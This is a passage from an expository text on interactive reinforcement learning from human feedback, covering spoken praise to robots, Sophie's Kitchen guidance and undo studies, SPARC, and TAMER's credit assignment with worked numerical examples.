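The recordings also suggest why a fixed list of praise words would work badly for many users. Participants used an average of 12.3 different expressions for approval and 13.4 for disapproval, but one person used a single phrase for each, while another used 30 and 28. Eight of the ten participants used *chigau* ("wrong") as their most common reprimand, but on average each person shared a favourite phrase of praise with only one other participant. Individuals were more predictable than the group, since each person's six most common phrases for approval and for disapproval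 covered nearly 89% of that person's spoken feedback.

AIBO learned to understand feedback, but it did not learn the games from that feedback. In a picture-matching task, the designers had programmed AIBO to choose correctly more often, and faster, over time. Participants still gave this task an average rating of 1.36 for the statement "The robot learned through my feedback", on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, compared with 3.45 for Connect Four. A trainer's impression that a robot is learning from her feedback is therefore weak evidence that it is.

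Austermann and Yamada considered the recogniser reliable enough to teach a robot by reinforcement learning, though at that stage it worked only on stored recordings. Austermann's *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (2010) used staged situations to elicit commands too. In a simulated living room, the robot could have the light switched off and wait for its user to say "It's too dark here!" The program distinguished eight commands, with 16 possible objects or other details, at 84.45% accuracy. The robot could also provoke praise or reprimand by carrying out a command correctly or getting it wrong on purpose.

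### A price for every word

Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) used a simpler method to turn speech into rewards. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes their system as having a vocabulary of 250 words, some of which had fixed rewards, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". The trainer spoke while the robot carried out its task, and the program ignored tone.

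The method is a form of reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to those of the task to speed up learning. Here the extra rewards came from the trainer's words. The learning algorithm was SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning looks ahead to the best next action, but SARSA looks ahead to the action that the robot actually takes next:

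new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (environmental reward + value of the word + discount factor × estimate for the next action taken − old estimate)

Suppose that, in the corridor with two doors, the trainer says "excellent" as the robot goes through the left door for the first time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the extra term raises the door's estimate from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 50 + 0) = 25. Without the word, the estimate would still be 0, so one timely word can replace several trips.

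A mistaken word changes the robot's estimates just as quickly. If a trainer who has never heard of the strong charger says "excellent" at the right door, that door's estimate rises to 0.5 × (2 + 50) = 26, although the charger behind it is worth only 2. If she repeats the praise on every visit, the estimate approaches 52, far above the left door's true value of 9. If she falls silent after the first visit, the estimate drops to 14 on the next trip and to 8 on the one after. A robot that had already learned the left door's value would then switch back. The task's own reward can correct an occasional mistake, but not consistent mistakes by a trainer whose words are given such large reward values.

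Word scores have a practical advantage over tone, since "terrible" counts the same in a flat voice as in an angry one, provided the speech recogniser detects it. Knierim and colleagues, who explored adding prosody to TAMER, cite several other voice-trained learners that rely only on words. In one, a set of words maps directly onto actions, so the speaker guides the robot, which never has to work out what a judgement refers to.

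### What people said to a robot dinosaur

Nico, AIBO and the word-scoring robot all depended on their designers' assumptions about how people give feedback. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2009) examined how people give it without a script. Participants talked one-on-one to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. Each of the study's three findings poses a problem for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

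People varied what they said depending on how well the robot had been doing. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is stationary, meaning that the rule for giving it does not change over time, and that it does not depend on the path the robot took to a state. If a trainer greets the dinosaur's first correct choice, after three failures, with delight, a program might score her response as 2. Once the robot chooses correctly every time, she only murmurs approval, scored as 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the correct choice rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.75 and 0.625, although the robot is doing exactly what she wants. A designer could include the robot's recent record in its state, but remembering whether each of the last three attempts succeeded turns every state into eight, and the robot has to gather experience in all of them.

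People also spoke before the robot had finished acting. Suppose the dinosaur has just knocked down the correct building and is turning towards a wrong one when its trainer says "no, no". A learner that attaches feedback to its last completed action will punish the correct choice. Shifting every reward further back in time might help with a slow trainer, but it makes this error worse. Kim and colleagues divided speech to the robot into direction, given before an action, guidance, given while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback, given after a completed action. Their use of "guidance" is narrower than usual in this field. A robot that can tell these phases apart could treat an early "no" as a reason to stop and reconsider. It would have to make its intentions visible, for example by looking briefly at a building before striking it.

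Turn-taking reduces the problem but does not remove it. Nico's trainer responded after each wave, and AIBO wagged its tail when it was ready for feedback. Austermann and Yamada found that trainers still gave an average of 3.43 rewards per action while AIBO waited, usually a touch and one to four utterances. A program that applied a separate update for each reward would learn more from a talkative trainer's casual approval than from a terse trainer's firm approval.

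The third finding was that people used intensely emotional tones without being asked. This is encouraging for recognisers like Kismet's, which did much better with strong praise and reprimand than with weaker versions. But a learner that reduces every utterance to +1 or −1 discards the intensity. If the designer scales the reward by intensity, the reward will also vary with the trainer's surprise and the robot's recent history. Knocking down toy buildings may excite people more than most jobs they would give a robot.

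### Spoken correction in 2025 and 2026

Large language models, which can interpret free speech once software has transcribed it, have changed what robots do with a trainer's comments. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) describes ECLAIR, a system that remains close to the older experiments. Human teachers speak to it, and a language model interprets their evaluation, correction or guidance within interactive reinforcement learning. This addresses one weakness of fixed word scores, because a language model can recognise "that's the wrong cup" as criticism even though nobody has assigned a number to "cup". However, the model interprets language, and the description includes no role for the trainer's tone.

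Other robots treat a comment as an instruction and use no reward. *Hi Robot* (2025) presents a system in which an upper layer uses the user's request and any feedback to choose the next step, and a lower layer turns that step into movement. ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), asks a person for a correction after a failure or at the end of an attempt. It stores the correction as a short written rule or a piece of code and consults it when writing new programs for the robot, so the person should not have to correct the same mistake in a later session. The person can specify what to change, which Nico's trainer could not do with tone alone, but the stored version does not record how annoyed or amused the person sounded.

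Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. According to *VLAS* (2025), the most common way to let people speak to such a robot is to convert their speech to text with a separate program. This removes the speaker's tone before the model receives the instruction, so the transcript of "not there" is the same whether the speaker is laughing or alarmed.

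Some newer models, including VLAS and Speech-π0.5, accept spoken instructions without transcribing them first. Speech-π0.5, the model in *Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), compresses encoded speech into 32 units that the robot's model can process. It responded three times faster than a system with a transcription step and had a competitive success rate on a standard set of manipulation tasks. *From Instruction to Event* (2026) notes that speech models which bypass text can also retain tone and emotion. But VLAS and Speech-π0.5 use speech for instructions, and a robot that learned from praise would also need training in which a pleased or angry voice changed its later behaviour.

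*Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (2026) describes ProRobo, a system that comes closer to using the voice itself. It chooses a suitable robot action from sound and video of a person. Its action-choosing model did consistently better with sound alone than with video alone, and best with both. The researchers thought that the words, the character of the voice and non-verbal sounds all probably helped, but comparing sound with video cannot separate their effects. A weary voice might prompt ProRobo to offer help, but the system does not treat the voice as feedback on what it has just done.

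A robot that learned from tone of voice would have to cope with how people talk to robots, which recordings of parents and infants cannot prepare it for. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses a conversation in which a man says goodbye to a robot and the robot responds with "what?" before he can finish. He speaks to the robot louder and slightly more slowly than in the surrounding conversation, with marked prosody and clearer pronunciation, and he lowers his voice for asides to the woman beside him. A screen on the robot's chest shows him what its speech recogniser has picked up, so he can adjust. A learner that took loudness as a sign of disapproval could easily mistake this careful farewell for a scolding.

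## How do people reward a simulated robot, and which learner suits them?

A program that learns from a voice can fail to recognise praise or misjudge what the praise was for. Andrea Thomaz, Cynthia Breazeal and their colleagues at MIT avoided the first problem in their computer game Sophie's Kitchen, where people trained a simulated robot with a mouse instead of speech. The program received each reward at exactly the size the trainer had chosen, so any remaining misunderstanding came from what people meant by a reward and how the learning algorithm used it.

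### Baking a cake in 28 actions

The robot, called Sophie, stands in a kitchen between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To bake a cake, the robot has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot can turn left or right to face another location, pick up an object in front of it, put down the object it is holding, or use that object on another one. It can hold only one object at a time.

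A state in this game consists of the direction Sophie is facing, the location of each object, and the contents of the bowl and tray. There are about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. At the start, for example, the robot can pick up any of five objects or turn either way. Thomaz lists one successful recipe of 28 actions, which starts with picking up the bowl, turning to the table, putting the bowl down and turning back to the shelf.

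Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters. A disaster subtracts 1 point and sends the robot back to the start. Every other state except the finished cake subtracts 0.04 points, which favours short recipes.

Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. At each step it chose at random among the actions whose estimates were the highest or very close to it. The discount factor is low for such a long task. If a finished cake were worth 1 point, it would add only 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, to the value of the first of the 28 actions. With the cake as its only reward, Sophie would have almost no evidence that picking up the bowl was a good start, so it has to learn mostly from the trainer's rewards along the way.

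To give a reward, the trainer dragged the mouse up to draw a green bar or down to draw a red one. The length of the bar set the reward, from −1 to +1, and releasing the button sent it. Sophie kept acting meanwhile. If the trainer sent several rewards between two actions, the program used only the last one.

A trainer could also direct feedback at a particular object by clicking on it before drawing the bar. The researchers expected people to want to comment on one part of the scene. They recorded the clicks to study the trainers, but the learning algorithm did not use them, so a reward for the bowl, for example, was treated like any other reward.

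### What 18 trainers did

In the first user study in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people from the campus community to train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The researchers told participants that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. The robot then tried to bake the cake alone, and participants received between $5 and $10 depending on how far it got. The program logged every action and reward, and the researchers interviewed each participant afterwards.

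All but one of the 18 participants taught the task successfully. They had some experience with machine learning, rating it 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. A software error cut short four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

Many participants used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, despite the instructions. If object rewards had been feedback on past actions, they should mostly have referred to the last object Sophie used, but for eight people, fewer than half did. Fifteen of the 18 participants also gave rewards for the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No good recipe would involve putting either one back there empty, so praise for it could only mean "use this". In the interviews, several participants said they had used object rewards to indicate the next object, and some added that it did not seem to work.

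Using rewards to guide Sophie's next action could not have worked, because Q-learning applies a reward to the last action. Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon at the start of the game and puts it back on the shelf. The trainer then clicks on the bowl and draws a full green bar, meaning "take this one". Leaving aside the 0.04-point penalty, Q-learning raises its estimate for putting the spoon back from 0 to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and leaves its estimate for picking up the bowl at 0.

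The error then spreads. If Sophie happens to pick up the spoon again, that action leads to a state with an action worth 0.3, so its own estimate rises too:

0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675

Picking up the spoon now has a higher estimated value than picking up the bowl. The trainer sees the robot reach for the wrong object and may well reward the bowl again, which would make the mistake worse.

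The game probably encouraged this use of rewards, because clicking on an object feels like pointing at it. The study is good evidence that people want to guide a robot when they can point. It is weaker evidence about rewards not attached to an object, because the log doesn't show whether people meant them for past or future actions.

### Why was most of the feedback positive?

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first thought this was because the robot improved and earned more praise. But most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

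They suggested two explanations. People may treat the robot as a social partner that needs encouragement, and some participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or people may stop punishing it because punishment seems to have no effect. If a trainer punishes Sophie with −1 for picking up the tray too early, the estimate for that action falls to −0.3, but the robot is still holding the tray. The lower estimate only changes its behaviour the next time it faces the same choice, which may be many actions later, so until then it appears to be ignoring the trainer.

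A majority of positive rewards is not necessarily a mistake, since even a robot that acts at random will sometimes do something useful. A stricter test would compare each reward with the quality of the action before it. But encouragement can easily mislead this kind of learner. Suppose Sophie picks up the eggs before the bowl is on the table, and the trainer sends a reward of 0.3 as encouragement. The estimate for picking up the eggs rises to 0.09. The better action, picking up the bowl, is untried and still at 0, so the robot will tend to take the eggs again. The algorithm has no way to represent "that was wrong, but keep going". People also lean towards praise when they train robots by voice, and for a learner that adds up future rewards, excess praise can make continuing a task worth more than finishing it.

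### Trainers learn about the learner

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving feedback, as Cobot's users had. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session, and by the third quarter many people were giving close to one reward per action, or more than one.

According to the interviews, people gave more rewards once they realised that their feedback was helping. Many had worked out from Sophie's behaviour that it learned in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is how Q-learning looks from outside, because the robot's estimates change unseen while it wanders through an attempt, and the improvement becomes visible only after a failure sends it back to the start. Participants also found that object rewards had no special effect, and many stopped using them.

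Like the people who talked to the robot dinosaur, these trainers changed how they gave feedback, and Q-learning will treat the change as a difference in the value of the actions. A cook can add the flour or the eggs first with the same result. Suppose Sophie tries flour first early in the session, when the trainer rewards half of its correct actions, and eggs first later, when she rewards them all. Eggs first will seem better, although the trainer has no preference. People also gave the fewest rewards early on, when Q-learning benefits most from them because they steer its exploration.

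Thomaz and colleagues concluded that designers should change the learner to suit the way people teach. They then tried several changes, most of them in the same game.

### A separate channel for guidance

The first redesign removed object rewards from the game. The trainer could still draw a bar with the left mouse button, but a right click now put a yellow square around an object, which the instructions described as a way to direct Sophie's attention.

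The algorithm also changed so that Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the trainer gave guidance by marking an object during the pause, the robot chose at random among the actions that involved it. Otherwise, the robot used its estimates to choose, as before. After the action, the trainer could give a reward, which updated the estimates in the usual way.

In many states, marking an object is almost the same as giving an order. At the start of the game, marking the bowl reduces seven possible actions to one, picking it up. If Sophie is standing at the table with the flour and the trainer marks the bowl, the only matching action is to add the flour. But the trainer cannot mark a direction, so the robot still has to learn for itself when to turn.

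Thomaz tested the change in two ways. First she trained 20 robots herself on a slightly simplified task, ten with guidance and ten without. She rewarded or punished every action and, when giving guidance, marked the right object at every opportunity. Then she compared two groups of ordinary players, one using guidance and rewards and the other using only rewards. The table shows how much lower each measure was with guidance.

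| Measure | Thomaz as trainer | Ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 30% | 48.8% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 39% | 54.9% |
| Attempts that ended in failure | 48% | 37.5% |
| Failures before the first success | 45% | 41.2% |
| Different states visited | 40% | 49.6% |

Ordinary players needed an average of 816 actions without guidance and about 370 with it. With guidance, the share of time their robots spent in useful states also rose from 60.3% to 72.4%. Thomaz defined a state as useful if it lies on a route to a cake that is at most a quarter longer than the shortest one.

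These are large improvements for a simple change, and Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, presented them as a reason to study the person and the learner together. However, the measures count actions and attempts rather than minutes, and a pause of 1.5 seconds before each of 370 actions adds more than nine minutes. The experiment also shows that people can use guidance well, but not that the robot learns more from each reward, because some of the gain comes from having a person choose the next object.

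A designer can also keep a single channel and have the robot show what it is about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* does this with Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, by modifying the learning method TAMER to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. A trainer can then object before the robot acts, as a parent shouts when a child is about to do something dangerous, and the robot can learn to avoid a disaster without causing one first. In Sophie's Kitchen, a trainer who saw the eggs heading for the oven could send a red bar, but the program would apply it to the action the robot had just finished.

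### Gaze that shows uncertainty

Guidance is most useful when the robot has no clear preference, but the trainer cannot see its estimates. Thomaz therefore made Sophie look at the objects it was considering. Before acting, the robot looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose estimate was the highest or close to it. With four equally good candidates, it might look at the bowl, flour, eggs and spoon in turn. The robot therefore took longer to act when it was uncertain, and the trainer could mark an object while the robot was looking around.

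Thomaz put the game on the web and compared players who had only the guidance channel with players who also saw the robot's gaze. She counted a moment as highly uncertain if the robot had at least three equally good actions, and as less uncertain if it had three or fewer.

| Share of a player's guidance given when | Guidance only | Guidance and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie had three choices or fewer | 85% | 79% |
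| Sophie had three choices or more | 36% | 48% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The columns add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three choices count in both rows. After subtracting this overlap, the share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had more than three choices was 15% without gaze and 21% with it. So gaze moved guidance towards moments when the robot needed it, but most guidance still came at other times.

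It is also unclear how much the gaze itself contributed. With gaze, the robot paused longer when it was more uncertain, which gave people more time to respond at those moments, while without gaze the pause was always the same length. Thomaz argued that the fixed pause still left ample opportunity for guidance, but a robot that paused longer when uncertain, without looking at anything, would have been a useful comparison. The result is also about when people gave guidance, not how quickly the robot learned to bake.

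An experiment with Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot, gives some support for the use of gaze, although it did not involve rewards. People taught Leonardo the names of coloured buttons by speaking and pointing. When it showed its attention through gaze and other gestures, people asked it to demonstrate what it knew an average of 1.4 times, compared with 6.9 when it did not. They also noticed mistakes sooner, such as when the robot was still looking at the red button while they named the blue one. However, the difference in the time taken to name all the buttons was not quite significant.

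### A channel for encouragement

If people praise a robot to keep it motivated, one remedy is to give them a separate channel for encouragement. In an article on designing the learning algorithm, Thomaz and Breazeal added a motivation channel alongside reward and guidance to see whether trainers wanted to send messages that were not about a particular action.

At that stage, the program treated this message as an ordinary reward, so a trainer who used it to encourage the robot after a wrong action would still reinforce the mistake. The channel could help researchers learn what people mean by praise, but the robot would benefit only if the algorithm left encouragement out of its estimates. But some people would probably use the channel to approve of a specific action, and the robot would then lose useful feedback.

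### Punishment as a request to undo

The last redesign dealt with the robot's apparent lack of response to punishment. Thomaz argued that praise fairly clearly means that the last action was good, while punishment means that it was bad and often also that the robot should do something about it now. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, likewise start from the finding that trainers use the two kinds of feedback differently.

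The new rule applied whenever the trainer sent a reward below −0.25. The program lowered its estimate for the last action as usual, and if the action was reversible, Sophie reversed it at once by putting down an object it had picked up, picking up one it had put down, or turning back. It could not reverse some actions, such as adding eggs to the bowl. After a milder punishment, it carried on as before.

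When the trainer punishes the robot for picking up the tray too early, the robot puts it back. The trainer sees an immediate response, and the robot faces the same choice again with a lower estimate of the value of picking up the tray. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot would keep wandering around the kitchen with the tray.

Thomaz tested the rule online with 97 people who were not experts.

| Average for each player | Ordinary Q-learning | With undo | Change |
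|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended in failure | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failures before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | −21% |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 | −12% |

The first three improvements were statistically significant, and the robot also visited significantly fewer different states. The reduction in total actions was not significant (p = 0.095), even on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by looking for a difference only in the predicted direction. The undo response clearly made training safer and helped the robot bake its first cake sooner, but the evidence that it shortened training overall is weak. Fewer failures would matter more for a physical robot than for Sophie, because a real robot cannot simply start again after one.

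The rule depends on timing. If a trainer is slow to punish a wrong turn, and the robot has just picked up the right object, the robot will put the object down. Thomaz and colleagues had also hoped that a visible response would encourage people to punish more, but this experiment measured the robot's learning, so it cannot show whether the trainers' feedback became less one-sided.

Reversing the last action is also only one possible response to a complaint. When people taught Leonardo to press buttons, it demonstrated what it had learned and waited for feedback. A speech recogniser with a small vocabulary picked up phrases such as "good" and "not quite", but ignored tone of voice. After "not quite", Leonardo kept what it had done and waited for the person to take it through the missing steps. If it had pressed two of three buttons, undoing the second press would have lost progress. Thomaz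 thought a robot would need both responses, but it cannot tell which one to use from the trainer's "no" alone.

### What happens when the trainer takes control

MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, concludes that a learner designed around people's habits learns more quickly and effectively. A later experiment by Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared this improved learner with a system that gave the trainer control over every action. The results cast doubt on how well even the improved learner works for the general public.

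In their system, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the robot looks at the object or location it is about to use before each action. The trainer has two seconds to click on something else, and the robot then performs the corresponding action instead. She never draws a reward bar. The program assigns 0.5 to an action she chose and 0.25 to one she allowed, since not clicking counts as approval, and it leaves its estimate for the rejected action unchanged.

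The other system combined the reward bar with guidance, gaze and undo. Senft and colleagues rebuilt the game from published descriptions because the original code was unavailable. Most of their 40 participants, a mix of students and other local people, knew little about machine learning. Each participant trained the robot three times with one system and three times with the other, and half started with SPARC. A session could last up to 25 minutes. The robot then made one attempt alone and scored from 0 to 6 for the steps it completed, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven.

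SPARC produced significantly higher scores and fewer failures during training, whichever system people used first. Only 12.5% of participants taught the whole task using rewards and guidance, while 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions ended with a cake. SPARC sessions were also shorter, and the table gives the median training time in minutes.

| System | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
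| Rewards and guidance, used first | 16.3 | 7.44 | 6.17 |
| Rewards and guidance, used second | 9.36 | 5.18 | 3.01 |
| SPARC, used first | 8.97 | 3.57 | 2.49 |
| SPARC, used second | 3.97 | 2.45 | 1.53 |

People using SPARC took less time over the sessions while keeping their good results. Times also fell with rewards and guidance, but scores stayed low, and Senft and colleagues suspected that people were losing the motivation to try. Participants also rated SPARC as less work. They needed fewer mouse inputs with it overall, although the difference in inputs was significant in only two of the six sessions when compared individually.

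Thirty-eight of the 40 participants said they preferred the SPARC robot, and half of all participants explained their choice with words related to control or instruction. Ten found the other robot more natural, for instance because it seemed to think for itself, but this did not make up for the frustration of having only partial control.

### Was reward the problem?

These results are hard to reconcile with the first study, in which 17 of 18 people taught the task with rewards alone. Senft and colleagues point to their participants' lack of experience. Their average familiarity with machine learning was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, a fifth of the way up, while the average in the first study was almost halfway up. The incentives also differed. The MIT participants earned more if the robot did well, whereas Senft's were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to persist with a robot that was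 not learning.

Senft and colleagues changed the Q-learning algorithm, which may matter more. They used the best estimate in the *current* state instead of the *next* one, so value could not pass back to earlier actions. They did this so that everything the robot learned came from the trainer, and said that ordinary Q-learning would perform better.

The change affected the two systems unequally. In the first study, people gave 0.77 rewards per action, so at least 23% of actions received none. In a recipe of 28 actions, that leaves at least six gaps. Suppose that the trainer forgets to reward a correct action, but the best action in the next state already has an estimate of 0.3. With the original settings, ordinary Q-learning still raises the estimate for the forgotten action:

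0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.0555

Without the backward step, and with every estimate in the current state at 0, the result is 0.3 × (−0.04) = −0.012. Every untried action now has a higher estimate than the correct one, and Senft's robot always chose the action with the highest estimate. SPARC had no such gaps because it rewarded every action automatically.

Senft and colleagues blamed inconsistent rewards for most of the failures. Results from an expert trainer, one of the researchers, support this explanation. The expert trained the robot five times with each system and always succeeded, but took 4.5 minutes with rewards and guidance and 36 seconds with SPARC. The robot also failed an average of 3.2 times during training with rewards and guidance, and never with SPARC. So rewards and guidance could teach the whole recipe, even with the altered algorithm, if the trainer followed a strict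 routine. Ordinary people did not follow one, and a method meant for them has to work with the rewards they actually give.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of SPARC made the difference, because SPARC changed two things at once. It let people control every action, including turns, which they could not control through the guidance channel. Turns make up 10 of the 28 actions in Thomaz's recipe. SPARC also removed the need to reward each correct action. A version with full control but manual rewards would separate the two effects, and a version with ordinary Q-learning would show how much the altered formula hurt the other system's performance. Until someone tests these versions, the experiment is strong evidence against expecting untrained people to teach a long task from scratch mainly through rewards, but weaker evidence against using rewards as one signal among several. Senft and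 colleagues cite a similar finding by Kaochar and colleagues, that feedback is better suited to fine-tuning a behaviour than to teaching it from scratch.

SPARC has a weakness too, because it counts inattention as praise. If the trainer looks away while the robot turns in the wrong direction, the program records a reward of 0.25 for the mistake. Senft and colleagues saw robots get stuck in loops, such as turning left and then right, until the trainer stepped in. The trainer therefore has to watch the whole time, at least until the robot is reliable. More than a third of participants reached that point and let the robot complete a whole cake without any commands before they sent it to the final test.

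SPARC also requires the trainer to know the right action and choose it within two seconds. Senft's participants had an information sheet that explained how to bake the cake. Giving rewards requires less knowledge. Someone who cannot steer a robot across rough ground can still tell whether it has stumbled, so she can give it rewards but not useful commands.

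## How does TAMER learn from approval and disapproval?

The program in Sophie's Kitchen treated a trainer's reward as one part of a long-term total, like points in a game. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, then at the University of Texas at Austin, instead saw human reward as a judgement that already takes the consequences into account, so the learner doesn't need to work them out again. It can learn what the trainer approves of in each situation and do that.

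Knox and Stone first described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *TAMER* (2008). The method does not use environmental reward. If the task has a score, researchers use it only to measure how well the training went.

### Predicting the trainer's reward

TAMER assumes that the trainer has a rule in mind, H(s, a), for how much reward to give action a in state s. The program estimates this rule by supervised learning, fitting a model, Ĥ(s, a), to examples in which the input is a state and an action and the known answer is the trainer's feedback.

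In the early versions the estimate was a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the state and the action:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₙfₙ(s, a)

When the trainer gives a reward h, the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the error in its prediction:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + step size × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × fᵢ(s, a)

To act, it computes a prediction for every available action and takes the one with the highest:

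chosen action = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Suppose a program playing Tetris has one feature, the number of holes that a falling piece leaves beneath it. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The program places a piece that creates two holes, and the trainer sends −1. The new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0) × 2 = −0.2. The program now predicts −0.4 for any placement that creates two holes, −0.2 for one hole and 0 for none, so a single reprimand has changed its behaviour on boards it has never seen. Sophie's program, by contrast, kept a separate estimate for each action in each of about 10,000 states, so a reward in one state did not directly change the estimates for the others.

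TAMER's predictions only need to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer would, not match her rewards exactly, so small, cautious updates are enough.

If the trainer is silent, TAMER doesn't change its weights. A trip without praise therefore doesn't lower its prediction for a good action, whereas such a trip did lower the Q-learner's estimate in the two-door corridor.

TAMER also doesn't try actions at random. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explain that a trainer can keep punishing a bad action until the learner predicts less approval for it than for another action, and then the learner tries the other one. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good. If the best action hasn't occurred to her, the learner may never try it.

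In effect, TAMER has a discount factor of 0. Praise given at the charger doesn't change its estimate for the earlier choice of door, so the trainer has to approve of each step along the way. TAMER is therefore a *myopic learner*, meaning that it picks the action with the highest predicted immediate human reward and ignores later reward. The next section considers when this helps or hinders learning. Someone with a working SARSA program can easily convert it to TAMER by setting the discount factor to 0, replacing the environmental reward with h, skipping the update when h is 0, removing any mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps, and always choosing the action with the highest estimate. Knox and Stone advise a small step size of 0.01 or less.

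### Dividing the credit for a key press

In Tetris, the trainer has time to judge each placement while the next piece falls. Many tasks move faster. A robot that makes several decisions a second will have started its next action before the trainer can press a key.

Knox and Stone deal with this through a probability density p(x), a curve that shows how likely it is that a trainer responds x seconds after the behaviour she is judging. Take an action that began b seconds before the key press and ended e seconds before it. Its share of the credit is the area under the curve between those two times:

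credit = ∫ₑᵇ p(x) dx

The shares of all the recent actions add up to 1. The curve is zero below 0.2 seconds, based on the assumption that nobody reacts faster.

Suppose each action lasts half a second, and the trainer presses the approval key 0.3 seconds into the current one. The simplest curve spreads the delay evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The current action covers delays from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, a quarter of the range, and the previous action covers the rest. Knox and Stone also give an example with a gamma distribution (shape 2, scale 0.28), which rises quickly and tails off slowly. The last column of the table shows the shares if this curve starts at 0.2 seconds.

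| Action | When it took place | Credit with an even spread | Credit with a gamma curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | From 0.3 s ago until now | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Previous | 0.8 to 0.3 s ago | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Two back | 1.3 to 0.8 s ago | 0 | 0.27 |
| Three back | 1.8 to 1.3 s ago | 0 | 0.07 |

With the gamma curve, about 0.02 is left over for still earlier actions.

The program then multiplies the features of each of these actions by the action's credit, adds the results, and updates the weights as if the trainer had judged a single action with the combined features. With the even spread, if every action has its own weight, all the weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, an approval of +1 raises the prediction for the current action by 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and for the previous one by 0.075.

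The current action has therefore received some praise it may not deserve. Repetition should correct this if a different action follows the good one each time, because only the good one will consistently receive a large share of the praise. If the same two actions always occur together, the program cannot determine which one the praise was for.

The curve covers only positive delays, so it cannot account for feedback like the early feedback people gave the robot dinosaur. Knox and Stone addressed this by instructing trainers not to reward an action they expected but had not yet seen.

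### Tetris and Mountain Car

In these two experiments, trainers pressed "p" on a keyboard for positive feedback and "n" for negative. Later researchers tried tone of voice and facial expressions as input for TAMER.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. They could press a key several times to strengthen their feedback, or give none. After a first practice period, they received advice, such as to punish anything related to a bad pattern and to reward a long-awaited action heavily when it appeared. Only their third session counted, and Knox and Stone told them to expect it to take about 15 minutes.

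The 2008 experiment produced players that cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, and in 2009 the third-game average was 65.89 lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the player further. The table compares this result with the autonomous methods that Knox and Stone found in earlier publications.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
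|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | No learning until game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. The two highest-scoring methods tested whole policies over many games and kept modifying the successful ones, so they could discover ways of playing that no trainer had in mind. The next best early result after TAMER's came from a version of the relational learner that cleared about 42 lines in its third game. The relational learner's inventors rejected this version because its play collapsed by the fifth game and never recovered.

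The second task, Mountain Car, tested how TAMER divides credit among actions. A car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one of them, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Every 150 milliseconds, it chooses whether to accelerate left, right or not at all. TAMER spread the credit from each key press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, so each press affected three or four actions. The 19 trainers each taught three cars, with 20 attempts per car, and the first car counted as practice.

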